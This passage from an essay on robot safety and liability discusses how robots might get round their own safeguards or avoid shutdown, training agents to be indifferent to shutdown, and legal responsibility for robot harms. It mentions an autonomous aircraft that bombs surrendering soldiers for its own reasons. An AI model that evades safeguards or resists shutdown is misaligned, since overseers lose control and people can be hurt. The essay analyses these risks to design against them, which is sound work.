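Emergency stops that bypass software work less well for robots that are dangerous without power. A humanoid needs its balance software to sit down safely, so its stop has to rely on software. A separate computer that the robot's task-planning model can't access could handle the stop, but it would need control of the legs and good information about what was around them.

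### Workers who defeat guards

Engineers already have experience with opponents who adapt, because workers have always found ways around guards. Kenji Urada climbed over his robot's fence, and other workers tape down gate switches to save time. The guard slows down the job, so they look for a way to avoid it, as a robot would if the argument is right.

ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks, therefore calls for designers to consider why somebody would want to defeat one. If workers open a gate to look at a jam, a window may remove their reason for opening it. The delivery robot's designers could do the same by pausing the clock whenever the scanner stops the robot. Stops would then not add to its measured time, and the route past the beds would lose its advantage.

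Thorstad describes a more general version of this remedy, by Carissa Cullen and colleagues. They trained simulated agents to collect coins on a grid while showing no preference between a short run and a long one. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly, but Thorstad objects that this indifference makes them lose out on coins. When prolonging the game would earn more coins, a conventional agent usually prolongs it, while an indifferent one does so only about half the time. That loss might be acceptable for a delivery robot, since a hospital can send another.

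The comparison with workers is also discouraging, because decades of better guards have not stopped people from bypassing them, as the deaths during maintenance show. A worker tries a few tricks and mostly endangers himself, but a training program can try millions of ways around a safeguard in simulation before the maker copies the result to every robot in the fleet.

### Cruise control and the cause test

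Simple machines can also push against a safeguard. A car's cruise control opens the throttle when the car slows down, so if it stayed on when the driver braked, the engine would work against the brakes. Designers therefore make the brake pedal switch it off. On the 737 MAX, MCAS pushed the nose down again after the pilots had raised it. Each system works toward a goal against resistance, but only in one fixed way that an engineer can write down, and it cannot find another way if someone blocks that one.

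Workers also look for ways round safeguards, but the cause test compares robots with artefacts, not people. Software agents might count as a precedent, but the robot dog ran on the same kind of model, so citing them only means that the new danger lies in the robot's software rather than its body. On the cause test, then, a robot that finds its own way round a safeguard differs in kind from presses, plants and conventional control systems.

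This "yes" rests more on the argument than on evidence. If the DeepMind team is right about the shutdown tests, an incomplete specification caused the results, and incomplete specifications have long caused accidents. The accident records described earlier contain no clear case of a robot hurting somebody by working against its own safeguards, and a fenced arm that repeats a programmed movement can't work against them.

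The result of the method test depends on where the safeguard is. A performance level still describes how often a relay sticks, but not whether the robot will find a situation in which the relay doesn't matter. Engineers can extend their analysis by treating the robot's planning software like a human attacker. For each barrier, they can check whether the robot could disable it, avoid it or keep people from using it. They can also train a copy of the software in simulation to get past the barrier, then fix the weaknesses it finds. These steps should be enough for a slow delivery robot with a hard-wired speed limit and power cutoff.

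A safeguard may itself be a learned component, such as one that checks whether a kitchen robot is about to pour bleach into a cup. Engineers would then have to show that the planning software will never find a harmful action that the checking software approves. Performance levels and safety integrity levels do not measure this.

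## Should the law treat robots as ordinary products?

If a robot gets around its safeguard and hurts somebody, a court has to decide who pays and whether anyone deserves punishment. With a power press, the law has long held the maker liable for defects and the employer liable for missing guards, while the press itself has no liability. Some lawyers and roboticists think the same rules will work for robots, while others expect that the law will have to change because of robots.

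### Five principles

In September 2010, two British research councils brought together engineers, lawyers, artists and social scientists to discuss robots. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that officials were afraid the public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The participants drafted five principles, which went online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, later published them in a journal. In short:

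1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured, and nobody should use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

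Asimov's laws are rules for robots, whereas these principles are for the people who design, sell and use them. In discussing the fifth principle, Boden and colleagues thought cars were a better model for robots than pets were. A British register recorded who was responsible for each car, but nobody had to register as the owner of a dog or cat. A register of robots wouldn't settle who pays, since a designer and a user might share the fault, but an injured person could use it to find someone to approach first.

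Bryson, who helped draft the principles, argues that a robot's maker should have exactly as much responsibility as the maker of a car or a power tool. She wants to stop companies from avoiding liability by claiming that robots are special. She thinks existing British law should be adequate for robots that companies manufacture and sell, but she doesn't extend this to every robot, since an artist might build a one-off that is nothing like a mass-produced product.

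### A robot that works perfectly

Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, objects that a product's safety depends on where people use it. Her example is a robot that helps hospital patients drink. Dehydration is common and serious among elderly patients. The robot never spills, scalds or gives anyone too much, but patients who drink more need the toilet more. Some wet the bed, so staff may fit catheters, which can leave patients permanently incontinent. Others fall on their way to the toilet.

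Suppose a robot leads each of a ward's 30 patients to make one extra trip a night. That adds 900 trips a month, and if one in 450 ends in a fall, the robot will cause two falls a month even though it has no defect. The ward may still be better off with the robot, but nobody can find out whether it is by testing the robot in a laboratory.

This is a good objection to the idea that a maker can finish the safety work before delivery, but a weaker one to calling robots products, because a medicine's side effects also depend on the patient, and a chemical plant is more dangerous near a city than in a desert.

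Boddington also points out that when a robot replaces a person, that person's responsibilities pass to somebody else or get lost. For example, an assistant who brings a patient water may also notice that the patient has become confused. If the hospital buys a robot to bring the water and gives nobody the job of noticing, it has created a danger that doesn't appear in the robot's specification.

### Three qualities that might make robots special

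The American judge Frank Easterbrook mocked a separate law for the internet by comparing it to a "law of the horse". Ordinary rules of contract and injury already cover people who sell horses, vets who treat them and horses that kick people. Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, thinks robots are different. He calls a technology legally exceptional if the law or its institutions must change systematically to preserve or replace the existing balance of values. Railways may qualify, because they helped to spread the rule that people must pay for harm they cause by carelessness. So a technology can be exceptional in Calo's sense without differing in kind from everything before it.

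His case rests on three qualities. The first is embodiment, meaning that a robot's software can physically injure people. American courts have mostly protected software makers from claims over lost data, so few people would sue Microsoft because Word froze and destroyed a manuscript. The courts have been much less lenient about physical injuries. Suppose a teenager writes an app for a household robot, and the app makes the robot drop a pan on somebody's foot. A court can't treat this like the lost manuscript, but it may doubt whether the app is a product, since American product liability has traditionally covered tangible things and did not cover an encyclopedia's errors about which mushrooms were poisonous.

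The second quality is emergence, Calo's word for useful behaviour that nobody could predict. An owner might tell a robot to deliver a parcel, and the robot might do so in an unexpected way that injures somebody. A criminal court would ask what the owner intended or knew, and a civil court would ask whether the owner should have foreseen the harm. Because the behaviour was unpredictable, nobody may be legally at fault for the injury.

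An old legal shortcut might not help people injured by robots either. When a barrel fell from an English warehouse onto a passer-by in the 19th century, the victim didn't have to prove what the owner had done wrong, because barrels rarely fall out of windows if people are careful. But this shortcut requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, and if several companies' robots treat the same hospital patient, perhaps nobody had exclusive control.

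The third quality is social valence, the tendency of people to react to robots partly as if they were alive. In Iraq, a soldier ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. American courts may compensate people hurt while rescuing a person, but not while rescuing a possession. Calo asks whether this is fair if people predictably become attached to robots. He also cites a Stanford study in which people who worked through a robot shared more of the blame for failure with it when it looked more human.

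Older artefacts have some of these qualities too:

| | Chemical plant | Control system | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Yes, if software controls the valves | Yes, as in the Therac-25 | Yes, as in the Patriot |
| Emergence | Surprising accidents, but rarely useful surprises | Yes, in programs that learn, such as some lift controllers | Possible if the weapon uses learned components |
| Social valence | Very little | Some, if it talks | Some, since crews name ships and guns |

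Calo says that robots are arguably the first technology to combine freely shared data and software with the power to injure. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had harmful software in 1985, but its users could not download apps for it. None of the older machines comes close to combining these qualities to the same degree as a household robot that learns, runs strangers' software and looks like a person. This supports the view that robots combine old dangers in a new way.

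### Balkin's reply

In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015) admires Calo's account but doubts that a technology has essential qualities. Thirty years earlier, people might have said that the essential feature of a mobile phone was making calls away from home, but by 2015 they mainly used their phones for other things.

On this view, what looks new about robots depends partly on existing law. Physical injury stands out because courts and Congress had already limited liability for other harms from software. If they had made software companies pay for lost manuscripts, the dropped pan would be less puzzling. Emergence also interests lawyers because it is hard to handle under existing law.

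Balkin also describes social valence differently. He says people seldom mistake robots for living things, but treat them as people for some purposes and as objects for others, often as it suits them. He expects owners to claim credit for what their robots create and to deny responsibility for the damage their robots do. For example, a company might advertise that its robot learns from experience, then argue in court that nobody could have predicted what it would learn.

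Balkin's argument weakens the claim that robots are dangerous in a new way because of what they are, but it doesn't imply that the law should stay the same. He expects robots to make the idea of foreseeable harm harder to apply, and lists the owner, operator, retailer, hardware designer and programmers among those who might have to pay.

### Steam boilers

In 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and 58 people died. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023), in *Robots Are Already Killing People*, use the disaster as a precedent for regulating robots. They write that companies at the time considered large steam machines too complex for hasty safety rules. The disaster led to regulation. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers demanded risk analysis and openness, which made the dangers understandable, and published its first boiler code about ten years after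 the explosion.

A written code works well for boilers because engineers can calculate the stress in a boiler's wall. For a cylinder, the stress is roughly *pr/t*, where *p* is the steam pressure, *r* the radius and *t* the thickness of the wall. If a boiler has a pressure of 1 million pascals, a radius of 0.9 metres and a wall 12 millimetres thick, the stress in the wall is 1,000,000 × 0.9 / 0.012 = 75 million pascals. If its steel breaks at 375 million pascals, the boiler has a safety factor of five. An inspector can check these figures without knowing what the factory makes.

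Limits on a robot arm's speed and force work in a similar way, so a code can cover them. But no formula like *pr/t* predicts how often a learned component will overlook a child. The boiler precedent is a good reason to distrust companies that say their machines are too complex to regulate, though it doesn't show that every complex machine will be as calculable as a boiler.

### The responsibility gap

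Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that for some actions of learning machines, nobody is responsible. His argument has three premises:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has this control. The manual tells operators what to expect, so they are responsible while the machine works as described, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't.
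3. A machine that keeps learning changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.

A candle illustrates the second premise. Someone who burns down their house with one is to blame, but the maker is to blame if the candle explodes. Matthias illustrates the third premise with an imagined robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a child. He adds that society won't give up learning machines, because simpler machines can't do some of the jobs it wants done.

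The third premise's step from "nobody could predict this action" to "nobody had enough control" is too quick. The pet's maker may not have expected it to gallop, but could have expected that a robot experimenting with its gait would sometimes run fast, and could have limited its speed. Matthias accepts part of this in a footnote about a lift that learns. Its manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, even if it couldn't foresee that one would strand an executive on the 34th floor.

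Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a related argument about weapons:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can justly take the blame for the deaths it causes, especially those of civilians.
2. The more a weapon makes its own decisions, the less its programmers and commanders are responsible for them.
3. The weapon can't be responsible either.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so for its own reasons, perhaps to avoid having to guard prisoners, and not because it has malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. He defends the first premise by saying that an army which kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that it would be impossible to prosecute war crimes.

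The second premise applies only to weapons far more independent than today's. Sparrow says a missile that only steers itself to a target raises no new ethical question. He also thinks anti-personnel mines already break the rule in his first premise, because nobody decides whom they kill. So even on his account, robots were not the first weapons to leave a responsibility gap.

Others think armies could close the responsibility gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robot does. The American military already does something similar when it requires a senior official to accept a weapon's remaining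 risks.

An officer who has to accept responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does has a strong reason to ask how well it works. But if the officer was careful and the weapon still bombs surrendering soldiers, convicting the officer of a war crime might be as unjust as convicting nobody.

### Paying without being to blame

Courts have long made people pay for accidents they couldn't foresee in detail. In the 1860s, water from an English mill owner's new reservoir burst through old shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had hired competent engineers and didn't know about the shafts, but the courts made him pay because he had brought something dangerous onto his land. In many countries, a nuclear plant's operator must pay for accident damage even if the operator wasn't careless. Union Carbide paid $470 million in 1989 to settle claims over the Bhopal gas leak,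 although people still dispute how water got into the tank that leaked.

Lawyers call this strict liability. It often still requires the type of harm to have been foreseeable, but not the way it came about. If a robot runs around a flat, a collision with a child is a foreseeable type of harm, whether or not anyone expected the robot to gallop.

Suppose a company's 10,000 hospital robots injure five patients a year, at an average cost of £100,000. Under strict liability, the company pays for these injuries whether or not it was careless. That comes to £500,000 a year, or £50 per robot, which it can add to the price. If patients have to prove carelessness and only one in five can, the other four bear £400,000 between them. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to prevent injuries even where no court would have found it careless. Balkin warns that strict liability may discourage innovation.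 A small firm might also need insurance to survive a single large claim.

Strict liability deals with compensation but not with blame. A company can owe a patient £100,000 even though none of its employees deserves to go to prison. Calo suggests that legislators might create a minor offence of deploying a robot capable of a particular harm, which would apply only if that harm then happened. This would mark the injury as a public wrong, but it might punish people who had taken every reasonable precaution.

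### Blaming the nearest person

A court may also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the company and its technology.

After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime, but they charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but Uber had left her alone in the car and rarely checked on its operators. The result is almost the opposite of what Matthias feared, because the law punished the operator but not the company that had made her lapse likely.

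The tendency to focus on the operator and overlook the designer is older than robots. The official report on the Vincennes refers to the captain many times but never to the company that designed his display. Legislators can address this problem. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, when an approved car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, and a company is responsible instead. The Act needs further regulations before it takes full effect.

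### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers robots together with presses, saws and other machinery. It leaves out weapons and most road vehicles, which have their own rules. Most manufacturers can check their own machines for compliance, but they must use an independent body for a short list of machines and parts. The list includes car lifts, cartridge-powered nail guns, safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines that contain such systems. The EU therefore keeps learned safety components within product law but requires closer checks on them.

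The wording leaves open whether a pedestrian detector needs the independent check if the manufacturer trains it and then freezes it, because its behaviour came from learning but no longer evolves. On a narrow reading it doesn't, though engineers would find it just as hard to show that it is safe. A learned component that only plans the robot's work isn't on the list either, even if its plans might bypass a safeguard.

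The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, such as managing risks, checking training data and allowing human oversight. As passed in 2024, it applied these duties to AI safety components in machinery that needs an independent check. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for AI in products until 2 August 2028. The negotiators who agreed on the amendments in May 2026 also described an exemption for machinery, under which the European Commission would write the AI requirements into the rules under the Machinery Regulation. If the exemption works as they described, robot makers will mostly follow one set of rules instead of two.

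Those two laws aim to prevent injuries, while the new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects and counts software as a product, which removes the doubt about whether the app that made the robot drop the pan is one. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any business. If the teenager had given the app away like this and the robot's maker had nothing to do with it, the victim might still have to prove that somebody was careless.

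The directive also answers part of Matthias's argument. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. The maker remains liable for defects that come from updates under its control. The court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

One remaining difficulty is that a maker can avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed this defence. A maker might use it for behaviour that nobody had seen in a robot before, though hardly for the general fact that learned components make mistakes.

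It is also unclear when a single mistake counts as a defect. If one bottle in 1,000 leaves a factory with a crack, that bottle is defective. But suppose a detector misses one person in 1,000. All copies of it are identical and perform as well as the maker promised, so a court could find all of them defective or none. The decision might depend on whether a better detector was available, or on how often a human would have missed the same person.

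### The responsibility test

The law can still assign responsibility for compensating people harmed by robots. It has a category for robots, and strict liability worked for reservoirs and nuclear plants whose owners had not foreseen exactly how they would fail. The EU has extended strict liability to software while keeping the concept of a product.

Blame is harder to assign. If a learned component kills somebody after its maker and operator have taken every reasonable precaution, nobody deserves punishment. On the strict test this isn't new, since older machines have also killed people without anyone being at fault. Matthias himself gives an example that involves no learning. A technician steers a vehicle on Mars by radio during a sandstorm and loses it in a hole. Matthias says nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Learning machines may make such cases more common, which would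 be a difference in degree.

Bryson is therefore right that a robot's maker should answer for it as a carmaker does, but she was too optimistic about existing law, at least outside Britain. The EU had to add rules on software, updates and proof before an injured person could hold a robot's maker liable in the same way. Applying the fifth principle also remains a practical problem. Many countries now require drone owners to register, but if a delivery robot knocks someone down on the pavement, there may be no register that shows who is responsible for the robot.
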